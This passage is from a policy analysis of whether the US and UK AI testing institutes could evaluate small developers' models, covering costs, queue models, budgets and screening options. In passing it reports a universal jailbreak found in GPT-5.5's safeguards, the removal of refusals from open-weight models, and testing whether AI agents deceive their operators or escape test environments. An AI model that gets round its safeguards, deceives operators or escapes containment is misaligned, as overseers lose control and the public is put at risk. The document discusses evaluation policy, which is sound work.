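The following example uses invented figures. A startup has ten employees, who each cost $180,000 a year, including taxes and benefits. It also rents 64 AI chips around the clock at $2.50 per chip per hour. The startup agrees to hold back its model for 30 days, the longest period of government access under the June order.

In the worst case, all other work stops while the company waits. In a milder case, two employees spend the month on the test and the testers use 16 of the chips, while everyone else starts on the next model.

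| Cost over 30 days | All work stops | Most work continues |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 10 × $180,000 × 30/365 ≈ $147,900 | 2 × $180,000 × 30/365 ≈ $29,600 |
| Computing | 64 × $2.50 × 720 hours = $115,200 | 16 × $2.50 × 720 hours = $28,800 |
| Total | $263,100 | $58,400 |

If the startup had $3 million and no income, it could pay for about 11 months of wages and computing, and the worst case would use up one of those months. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. That would have tripled both totals.

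Neither total includes legal fees, secure storage or lost sales. Lost sales could be the largest cost, especially if a rival published a better model during the hold.

An open-weight developer could reduce the loss by launching a hosted version and holding back only the weights. Z.ai did something similar in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. For the startup in the example, a two-week delay would cost about $122,800 if all work stopped, and income from the hosted version could cover part of that. A test during those two weeks would come after people had begun using the model but before anyone could download it.

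A university lab might have no product to sell while it waits. Grants may cover its wages, but a delay could cause it to miss a conference deadline or lose reserved time on a supercomputer.

### What the developer gets back

In return, the developer gets feedback from specialists it probably couldn't afford to hire, perhaps in time to fix a weakness before release. AISI also runs its tests on public models, so it can compare the new model with them.

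The most worrying findings may be the hardest for a developer to get. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to disclose results that might involve national security. A startup might hear that its model gave dangerous biology advice but not which answers caused concern, leaving it with little idea what to remove.

A developer that fixes a problem may not get a second test to check the repair. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts spent six hours red-teaming its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

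Shakeel Hashim argued in the article that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repairs worked. OpenAI answered that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. Hashim accepted that the repairs might be effective, and that OpenAI could also monitor users' requests and ban suspicious accounts. But he objected that companies are not obliged to act on what the institutes find.

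OpenAI's external red-teaming is some evidence that the model was safe to release. A second test by AISI would have been more convincing, because AISI had found the flaw and did not depend on OpenAI for its conclusions.

For an open-weight model, checking repaired refusals would help less, because users can remove the refusals. It would be more useful to test what the model can do without safeguards and, if the developer tries to remove a dangerous ability, whether the removal worked. A small developer should ask for time for this second test before setting a release date.

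Asking for a test is also less risky because developers have no duty to act on the results. A startup that goes to AISI keeps the right to release its model, though it would be in a difficult position if it ignored a serious warning and someone later used the model to cause harm.

### Who may publish the results

There is no public general rule on whether the developer or the institute may publish the results of a voluntary test, so a small developer would have to negotiate this with the institute. Publication matters most to a university, whose researchers would want to include the findings in their paper. In the United States, CAISI might not be free to agree to publication, because the White House restricted what it can publish in 2026.

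Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the restrictions developed. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June publication of CAISI's reports stopped.

Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put Trump's executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Wall Street Journal reported the pause on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. The newspaper's unnamed sources linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing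 results inside the government.

The White House did not confirm that reason. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Concern about misuse could justify omitting some details from a report, but it is a weaker reason for withholding whole reports. Some officials also believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so competition within the government may have contributed.

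Members of both parties objected. On June 30 the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Senator Ted Budd's office, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why officials had blocked the reports, removed the documents about testing agreements and ousted two directors (Khanna, 2026). He asked for answers by September 1. No reply appears to be public. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, according to ABC News.

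The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, but some publications still came out. CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2 on July 17, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. By early December, NIST's list of the center's publications also included an item on GLM-5.3 and new draft guidance. All three models are Chinese. Officials may have applied the halt only to American models, or they may be approving reports one by one.

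When CAISI withholds its results, developers who can't get a test lose a useful substitute. Budd argued that CAISI's research helps people who build models and benchmarks. The Kimi K3 report, for example, gives scores on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. A startup could run the same 41 tasks on its own model and compare its score with 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. A small difference may not be meaningful, since CAISI had reported 21% for GLM-5.2 earlier that month.

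The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. A small lab would struggle to build a simulation like this, but it can use the published results to judge how well open models can already hack.

Khanna was also concerned that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Small developers often adapt an existing open model because they can't afford to train their own. Without these results, a developer who starts from a Chinese model is less likely to notice a political slant before passing it on to users.

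The new guidance may replace some of the lost information about methods. NIST is accepting public comments on one draft, about uplift studies, until February 22, 2027. A university lab could use that draft to design its own study, but it would still need published results from other models for comparison.

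## How many models can the institutes test, and would there be a queue?

CAISI completed about two evaluations a month between its first agreements with developers and May 2026, and some of those were of models already available to the public. AISI has several times as much money and staff but devotes much of both to research. Neither institute appears to publish a queue or a waiting time. If there were a queue and the large labs went first, a small developer could wait more than a year, even at an institute with enough capacity to test everyone eventually.

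### Money and staff

AISI has £66 million a year. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI's working budget for 2026 at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. In July, Transformer put AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, a smaller gap than ABC News reported because Transformer included the loan.

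| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Leadership | Acting director | Interim director |

CAISI doesn't seem to publish its staff numbers, but IFP's cost estimates give a rough idea of how many people it can afford. IFP assumes that each technical post costs about $350,000 a year. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 18% of the new total for contractors and computing:

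$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per post

At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The true number could be higher, since IFP applies the same salary to everyone and support staff usually earn less. Under the same assumptions, a $15 million budget would leave CAISI about $1 million a year for computing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of national computing resources, though it shares them with other researchers.

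Neither institute can spend all its money and staff time on testing. AISI also studies how to control AI systems, how they influence people and how society can cope with them. CAISI also writes technical guidance, represents the United States in international discussions and helps the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before agencies use it.

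Transformer noted that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence that AISI's larger staff makes a difference, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

CAISI may get more money. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 financial year, including $16 million to expand work such as rapid testing of frontier systems and evaluations of Chinese models. In late June, a House spending ceiling limited the figure in one bill to $20 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to give CAISI a firmer legal basis, thought the center probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop.

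IFP estimates that with $26 million a year, CAISI could run its core tests on new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry. IFP thinks CAISI would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. The White House's request is close to the lower figure, so the money would probably help CAISI keep up with the leading models before it helped any startup.

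### Changes at the top

Chris Fall became director of CAISI after the White House removed Collin Burns in April, then resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman was due to take over (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). By November the head of NIST was filling in as acting director.

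The administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

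If CAISI has about 30 staff, three senior officials are a tenth of them. They might do the same work from the White House, and some people think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. But a university that wants a test would have more trouble finding out who could agree to one.

AISI's website also lists an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ. He has had the job since September 2025, so AISI has at least avoided CAISI's rapid turnover.

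### How many evaluations CAISI completes

NIST reported on May 5, 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The first agreements with developers date from August 2024, about 20 months earlier:

40 evaluations ÷ 20 months = 2 a month

NIST didn't give a starting date for the count. If it covers only the period since June 2025, when the center became CAISI, the rate is about 3.6 a month, so two to four a month is a reasonable range.

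CAISI's capacity for pre-release testing could be lower than this. NIST may have counted several evaluations of the same model separately, and the 40 evaluations include tests done after release. In April 2026, for example, CAISI staff evaluated DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, which left them less time for unreleased models.

CAISI may have been able to do more tests than companies asked for, since the number completed depends on how many models developers supplied as well as on how fast the staff worked. Testing has probably also become quicker in some ways, because CAISI can reuse tasks and software it has already built.

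AISI tested at least 11 frontier models released between April 2025 and April 2026, according to its hacking data. It also tested open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Some of the 11 may have had only the hacking tests, so the number isn't directly comparable with CAISI's.

### Why a cheap test can miss dangerous abilities

In July 2026 AISI reported that tests with small computing budgets can seriously underestimate what a model can do. An AI agent uses tokens each time it reads, reasons or tries something. Testers usually limit how many tokens it can use, and a model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with more tokens.

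AISI's researchers measured the effect by giving models much larger token budgets than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks, though not every model took every benchmark. Ten models attempted 71 short hacking tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. Five models also attempted "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

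The software notified the models when they had succeeded. When a run became too long for a model's working memory, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary. These methods are fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get even better performance from the same models.

The larger budgets made a big difference, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*:

- Models solved about 8% of the short hacking tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.
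- No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.
- With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, this rose to about 14 hours.

The last result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a test with a low token limit. Longer tasks need more tokens, so such a test hides the abilities that would let a model carry out a long attack. AISI's July comparison of open-weight models used a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks, so those models may also be better at hacking than their scores suggest.

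Extra computing raises scores more on some tests than on others. It added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it works.

### What larger budgets do to the number of tests

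Raising the limit on each run from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lets a run use 20 times as many tokens. If an institute had a fixed supply of tokens and every run reached the limit, it could test only one-twentieth as many models.

Further gains also take more tokens as the budget grows. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. The first doubling, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, adds 2.5 million per run, while going from 50 million to 100 million adds 50 million for a similar gain. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the same pattern in seven models, with no sign that extra computing stopped helping.

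In money, though, the increase is manageable. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular. At the average price, all the short hacking tasks would cost:

71 tasks × 5 runs × $10 = $3,550 per model

AISI pointed out that the expense comes from running many tasks many times. A full evaluation might need several such sets of tasks, and AISI has found that the newest models score even higher when they can use more than 100 million tokens.

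Staff would still cost more than computing in most tests. Suppose an institute has $1 million for testing, and each model takes two experts a month. At IFP's $350,000 a year per post, their time costs about $58,300 per model. If computing were very cheap, the institute could test 17 models. Adding five sets of tasks at $3,550 each would raise the cost per model to about $76,100, and the institute could test 13.

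Longer runs also create more work for people. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a task or failed because of a flaw in the test. If the longer records added a quarter to the experts' time, the same $1 million would cover only 11 models. These examples are invented, but they show that better testing can cut the number of models tested by a third even if the twentyfold increase in tokens never becomes the largest cost.

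AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives a reliable result and to predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. This could help small developers, because an institute might be able to rule out danger from a weak model quickly. In the tests of "The Last Ones", the oldest model stopped improving before it reached the token limit, apparently because it had done all it could. But on the short tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so an institute can't assume that a model is safe because it scores low on a small test.

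### How many models might need a test

There is no official estimate of how many models governments should test. The lowest count, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is 95 notable models from 2025. The report uses a list compiled by the research group Epoch AI, which chose models for reasons such as advanced performance or historical importance. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95, universities produced one, and collaborations and other organisations produced the rest.

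CAISI's rate of two a month would cover about a quarter of those 95 models. OpenAI and Google alone accounted for 31, or about 2.6 a month, so testing each of their releases could take up all of CAISI's time. Some notable models, especially small updates to earlier ones, would not need a full test.

Open-weight releases are harder to count. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable ones in 29 days in June and July:

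15 ÷ 29 × 365 ≈ 189 a year

This is a rough projection from one month, and the choice of notable models is subjective. The list includes models like GLM-5.2 and Inkling, but also a speech model and two models for reading documents, which have little to do with cyberattacks or weapons. An institute would therefore probably want to test far fewer than 189 models.

Adapted models are far more numerous. By August 2026, people had published 151,448 models based on Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face and were adding about 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. That is about 66,000 to 77,000 a year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 in total (Fortune, 2026), perhaps because it counts copies elsewhere or uses a broader definition.

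The number of public model collections on Hugging Face rose by about 530,000 in seven months, from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). No government institute could examine each of them.

Most adapted models don't need a test. Many are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, and their abilities should be similar to the original's. Others are for narrow uses such as translation or customer service. But if only one in 1,000 of the new Qwen-based models needed a test, that would be 66 to 77 tests a year, or about six a month. To test these models alone, CAISI would need to at least double its estimated testing rate.

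It would also take work to find that one in 1,000. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that descriptions tend to get shorter as people adapt a model and then adapt the result, and that more of the text comes from templates or is generated automatically. An institute therefore can't rely on a model's description to find out whether someone has removed the safeguards or added dangerous material.

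Popularity might be a better guide, but download figures don't exist until after a model's release. To do a useful pre-release test, an institute would have to spot a popular model before then. One model in Hugging Face's June and July list is Qwythos-9B, which a developer called Empero trained further on text generated by Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. People downloaded a compressed version 2.04 million times. That doesn't make Qwythos dangerous, and it is far smaller than Mythos and Fable, but it shows how quickly an adapted model can reach more people than many large companies' releases.

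These figures count models, and the number of developers who would ask for a test is probably much smaller. Most volunteers wouldn't want to wait, and many startups would worry about the cost or confidentiality. A better estimate would need the number of requests the institutes receive, which none of them appears to publish.

### Is there a queue to join?

None of the institutes appears to publish a queue, a typical waiting time or a rule about who goes first. CAISI's current mission page mentions voluntary agreements with developers but not how it schedules their tests. AISI has said it chooses models based on factors such as training compute and accessibility, but a small developer can't use these to estimate when its model would be tested. The EU AI Office doesn't take requests for model tests, so it doesn't need a queue.

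The American framework finished in August might contain a rule for which models get tested first, but the government has refused to release the framework, so a small developer can't find out.

The institutes can't test everything at once, so they must have some internal way of setting priorities. They probably discuss release dates with the companies they work with most and fit other tests around those dates. When a major company brings a launch forward, staff may have to postpone testing an open-weight model. An institute could do this sensibly without a formal list.

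A small developer can plan around a place in a queue more easily than around an unanswered request. If eight models are ahead of it and the institute starts four tests a month, the developer can expect to wait about two months, and can schedule its release around that or decide to skip the test. Its chances of being tested also improve as the tests ahead of it finish.

A developer who has emailed an institute and heard nothing can't tell whether it is considering the request, has decided against it or hasn't read it. Waiting another month doesn't necessarily bring a test closer, because the staff may choose a newer and more capable model each time they have a free slot. It is sensible to set a deadline and tell the institute, so that silence doesn't delay the release indefinitely.

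### How long a queue could be

A simple calculation shows what might happen if an institute accepted every request. The figures are invented, but the number of requests from large labs seems realistic, since OpenAI and Google together had 31 notable models in 2025.

One team can complete an average of c = 4 tests a month, and it finishes each test before starting another. Large labs send an average of L = 3 requests a month and small developers send 0.8, for a total of T = 3.8. Requests arrive at random, and the length of a test also varies at random (an M/M/1 queue).

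If the team takes requests in the order they arrive, the average wait before a test begins is:

T ÷ [c × (c − T)] = 3.8 ÷ (4 × 0.2) = 4.75 months

The wait is long even though the team can do slightly more tests than developers request, because requests sometimes arrive close together and some tests take longer than usual. With only 0.2 tests a month of spare capacity, the team needs a long time to catch up. It also can't save the time that goes unused when no one is waiting.

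Now suppose that large labs always go ahead of small developers, although the team still doesn't interrupt a test. The average waits become:

Large labs: T ÷ [c × (c − L)] = 3.8 ÷ (4 × 1) = 0.95 months

Small developers: T ÷ [(c − L) × (c − T)] = 3.8 ÷ (1 × 0.2) = 19 months

The average wait across all developers is still 4.75 months. Priority doesn't add capacity, so large labs wait less only because small developers wait longer. On average, about 15 small developers would be waiting at any time (0.8 requests a month × 19 months), though they send only about a fifth of the requests.

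Small changes in capacity have a large effect, as the table shows. All waits are averages in months and don't include the test itself.

| Situation | No priority | Large labs, with priority | Small developers, behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, 4 tests a month | 4.75 | 0.95 | 19 |
| One team, 3.9 tests a month | 9.7 | 1.1 | 42 |
| One team, 5 tests a month | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| One team, 4 tests a month, all the same length | 2.4 | 0.48 | 9.5 |
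| Two teams, 2 tests a month each | 4.6 | 0.93 | 18.5 |
| Two teams, 4 tests a month each | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Making tests 20% shorter would let the team do five a month and cut the small developers' wait from 19 months to less than two. If tests became about 5% longer, capacity would fall to 3.8 a month, the same as demand, and the queue would tend to keep growing rather than settle around a stable average. AISI's finding about larger computing budgets therefore matters to small developers, who would bear most of the extra delay if more thorough tests took longer.

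Dividing the existing staff into two parallel teams would barely change the wait, and every test would take twice as long because each team would work at half the speed. Adding a second team as large as the existing one would almost remove the wait, but it would cost about twice as much. An institute could get part of that benefit by paying outside firms to do some tests.

The queue model is much simpler than a real institute. Some tests need a biologist and others need a hacking expert, so one group of staff can be overloaded while another is free. Large labs also tell institutes about releases in advance, which makes the timing of their requests less random and should shorten the waits. A queue this close to full capacity would take many years to reach its long-run average, so developers who joined early would wait much less than 19 months.

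Some small developers would leave the queue. A startup running out of money or a university lab with a conference deadline would probably release its model untested after a couple of months. Each departure would shorten the wait for the others, and the institute might conclude from the short list that few small developers wanted a test.

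## Should the institutes test more small developers, and how could they?

The institutes have good reason to test a few more small developers, especially those whose open-weight or specialised models may have a dangerous ability that no downloadable model already has. Testing every small developer would use up experts' time for little benefit. The improvements requiring the fewest resources would be a short screening test and a clear way to apply for it. Members of Congress proposed several bills on AI testing in 2026, but most concern the largest companies, and none appears to have become law.

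### The case for testing the largest labs first

Testers are scarce, so it makes sense for them to start with the most capable models, where new dangers usually appear first. AISI gave the same reason in 2024 for choosing among models.

Testing closed models also helps officials prepare for open ones. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, pointed out in its 2024 *Recommendations* that closed models' abilities are a good guide to what open models will do later. It called the gap between them the "policymaking runway". If the gap is four months, as it was for GLM-5.2 in hacking, officials who learn of a dangerous ability in a closed model in February might have only until June to prepare for a model with the same ability that anyone can download.

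Some members of Congress also want new rules to concentrate on large companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican, supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of advanced AI, and said it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte wanted smaller innovators to spend their time building technology instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape". These are good reasons not to force startups to take a test, but they aren't reasons to refuse a startup that asks for one.

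Size is also a poor guide to danger in specialised models. NTIA noted that some AI tools for biological design had only hundreds of millions of parameters, while the US government's definition of a potentially dangerous model referred to tens of billions. Even among general-purpose models, Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 70B, which was almost nine times as large, on several benchmarks.

### The case for wider access

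NTIA also gave the main argument for testing open models before release, which is that a dangerous ability may be impossible to take back afterwards. It recommended that the government set criteria for which open models should be tested before release, and publish the results where possible. However, the framework that the White House finished in August 2026 leaves out open models.

This argument is weak when a model adds nothing to what people can already download, but much stronger when a university lab's model might be the first open one that can design a working toxin.

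The second argument is about competition. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, a policy fellow at the think tank Federation of American Scientists, warned in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that without published criteria the government could favour companies it already knows. Liu was writing about the "trusted partners" that get early access to other companies' models, but developers who want a test face a similar problem, since a company with a CAISI agreement already has a contact there.

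Being left out may also have advantages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, said the administration seemed more afraid of a "closed AI oligopoly" than of competition from Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. American open-model developers would also benefit from avoiding a delay, but they would keep that benefit if the test were optional, because those who didn't want it could still release their models immediately.

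### Could a voluntary review become a licence?

A developer might avoid an optional test because they fear the government will later make it compulsory. NTIA warned that licensing and other limits on access would impose "substantial burdens" on the open-weight ecosystem, and said the government should have significant evidence of risk before imposing them. A volunteer who adapts models at home would find a licence especially hard to manage.

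Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that there were doubts about the American process before officials had finished it. By December, a senator had proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers who take part now may be helping to build a licensing system.

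The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the June executive order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, told Axios that the framework was "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". That is reassuring for now, but a future president or Congress could change the rules. Small developers couldn't prevent this by refusing tests, because Congress could pass a licensing law whether or not they had taken part.

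An institute could reduce the worry by stating in the testing agreement that the developer may withdraw at any time and still decides when to release the model. It could also publish a promise not to treat untested models as unsafe.

### A short screening test

AISI's 2024 pilot scheme already starts with quick automated tests. AISI could open this stage to any small developer who applied and reserve full tests for models that score highly.

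An example with invented figures shows how much this could save. Small developers submit 200 models a year, close to the rate of notable open-weight releases in mid-2026, and 10 of the models have a dangerous ability. The screening test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

10 × 90% + 190 × 10% = 9 + 19 = 28 full tests

If screening takes two working days per model, it would cost about $636,000 a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical post. The full tests would cost about $2.1 million at $76,100 each, the price in the earlier example with large computing budgets. The total of $2.8 million is less than a fifth of the $15.2 million needed to test all 200 models fully, but it is more than a quarter of CAISI's yearly budget, so the center would probably need extra money.

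In this example the screen still misses one dangerous model, and its developer might take the result as proof of safety. A real screen could miss more, because small token budgets hide some hacking abilities, as AISI found. Lowering the score that triggers a full test would help catch such models, but it would also flag more harmless ones. If the screen wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless models, there would be 66 full tests, at a cost of about $5 million.

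A training-compute threshold would take even less work, since officials would only need to know how the developer trained the model. NTIA thought such thresholds could be a first step in choosing models for closer study. But small biology models would fall below the threshold, and volunteers' altered copies might too if it were based on the compute used for the changes.

### What a lab can learn from Inspect

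Small developers can do some of the screening themselves. The AI Security Institute released Inspect, its testing software, for free in May 2024. The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) invited the AI community to try Inspect and mentioned academia and startups among the groups that open-source software could help coordinate.

A test in Inspect consists mainly of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a method of scoring the results. A lab can run the same test before and after fine-tuning to see whether the changes added a dangerous ability. It can also remove the model's refusals and compare the result with a public model such as GLM-5.2. If the lab's version is no better at hacking, the release probably adds little risk in that area.

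The lab still has to pay for computing, but most funded labs could afford the roughly $3,550 needed to run a set of hacking tasks as large as AISI's.

University labs might get help with these costs. On June 25 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write into law the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that shares computing and data with researchers. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said it would help researchers and students develop safe AI (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill might do less for startups.

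A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the lab may have given it poor tools or too few tokens. Inspect also doesn't replace AISI's specialists and unpublished tasks, and its results don't show how much risk is acceptable.

Customers also have to trust the lab's account of its own test. If the lab published its test settings, others could repeat the test, at least on an open-weight model. But the lab should keep any dangerous answers private, so outsiders couldn't check the most worrying results as easily.

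### DualChem and other shared benchmarks

Scale AI, one of Inkling's four outside testers, built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISI. The two announced their research agreement in February 2025, and Scale unveiled the benchmark on October 28, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and how to make particular substances. The questions are realistic, and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier chemistry benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests.

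Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and low benefit, but found no such pattern. Even when a model identified possible harmful uses of a question, it usually answered.

Testing one more model on a benchmark like this takes little extra work, because experts have already written the questions. A startup could see how its model compares with 30 others, though small differences could be due to chance. With 600 questions, a score of 50% could vary by about four percentage points in either direction.

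However, Scale keeps the questions private, so a startup would need Scale or CAISI to run the test. Neither appears to have offered this to small developers or published a price. A lab with a drug-discovery model could reasonably ask for a DualChem score, which would take CAISI much less time than a full evaluation.

DualChem covers only chemistry and took 20 months from announcement to release. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again across any domains" the government cares about. Later tests may be quicker to produce, but Scale has a commercial interest in making the offer. Scale also works for AI developers, so CAISI would need to make sure the tests don't favour those customers.

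### Using federally funded research centres

Liu's plan for the review process in Executive Order 14409 would assign testing to centres that the government funds but universities or nonprofits usually run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests four centres with suitable experience, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

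Liu objects that the NSA both helps to write the classified benchmark and decides which models cross the threshold, and that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. Under the plan, a developer would still volunteer its model, and the Department of Defense would assign it to a research centre. The centre would run the benchmark on secure computers and report whether the model exceeded each threshold, or that the result was "undetermined". The NSA director would still make the final decision. Liu argues that the centres would be independent because they couldn't take money from the developers whose models they tested.

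The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the centres would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. They would start with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. If $20 million covers 15 evaluations and $50 million covers 30, each evaluation would cost about $1.3 million to $1.7 million.

If CAISI spent its whole $10 million budget on its estimated two evaluations a month, each would cost about $420,000. The centres' tests might be more thorough, but expanding CAISI looks like a cheaper way to test more models. Liu replies that Congress has not expanded CAISI's budget, and that its small staff may not be able to complete enough evaluations within 30 days. The centres also have the security clearances and facilities for classified work.

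Small developers would gain little directly. The centres would add capacity to a process that reportedly excludes open models, and Liu doesn't propose changing that rule or reserving tests for startups. Liu thinks published criteria for trusted partners would let more startups take part, but a cybersecurity startup could get early access to an OpenAI model this way and still be unable to get its own model tested. The Department of Defense doesn't appear to have adopted the plan.

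The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes another option, a new research centre under the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. The centre's work would include identifying AI security risks. A civilian centre might suit university labs better, especially those with foreign researchers, but the government would have to build it first.

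### Accredited private evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would have the government license private "independent verification organizations". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the idea because Congress wouldn't have to write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, likes that the licensed firms would compete and that the government could revoke a firm's licence for poor work.

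The version introduced in July would require only the largest developers to hire a verifier, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill's lowest tier covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, about 16 times the estimated number used to train Apertus. A developer in that tier would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks but would not have to hire a verifier.

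A startup could still choose to hire a licensed firm, and customers would have more reason to trust that firm's report. But under this bill, verifiers would mainly judge whether a company's safety procedures are good enough over time. A university lab with one model to publish would need a narrower service, and would have to pay for it because the July bill includes no subsidy for small developers.

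Good evaluators may be hard to find at first. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by December 31, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The promise is voluntary, with no deadline for finishing the audits. It could bring new firms into the market, but for a while a startup would compete with some of the world's richest companies for the same experts.

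A licence also wouldn't guarantee a good test. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A firm licensed a year ago might use tests that no longer suit current models.

Private firms usually lack classified knowledge of weapons too. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that an aide to Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested dividing the work. Government experts could test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers could examine whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. If the institutes left the agent tests to private testers, they would have more time for small developers' biology models.

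### Larger budgets and reserved places

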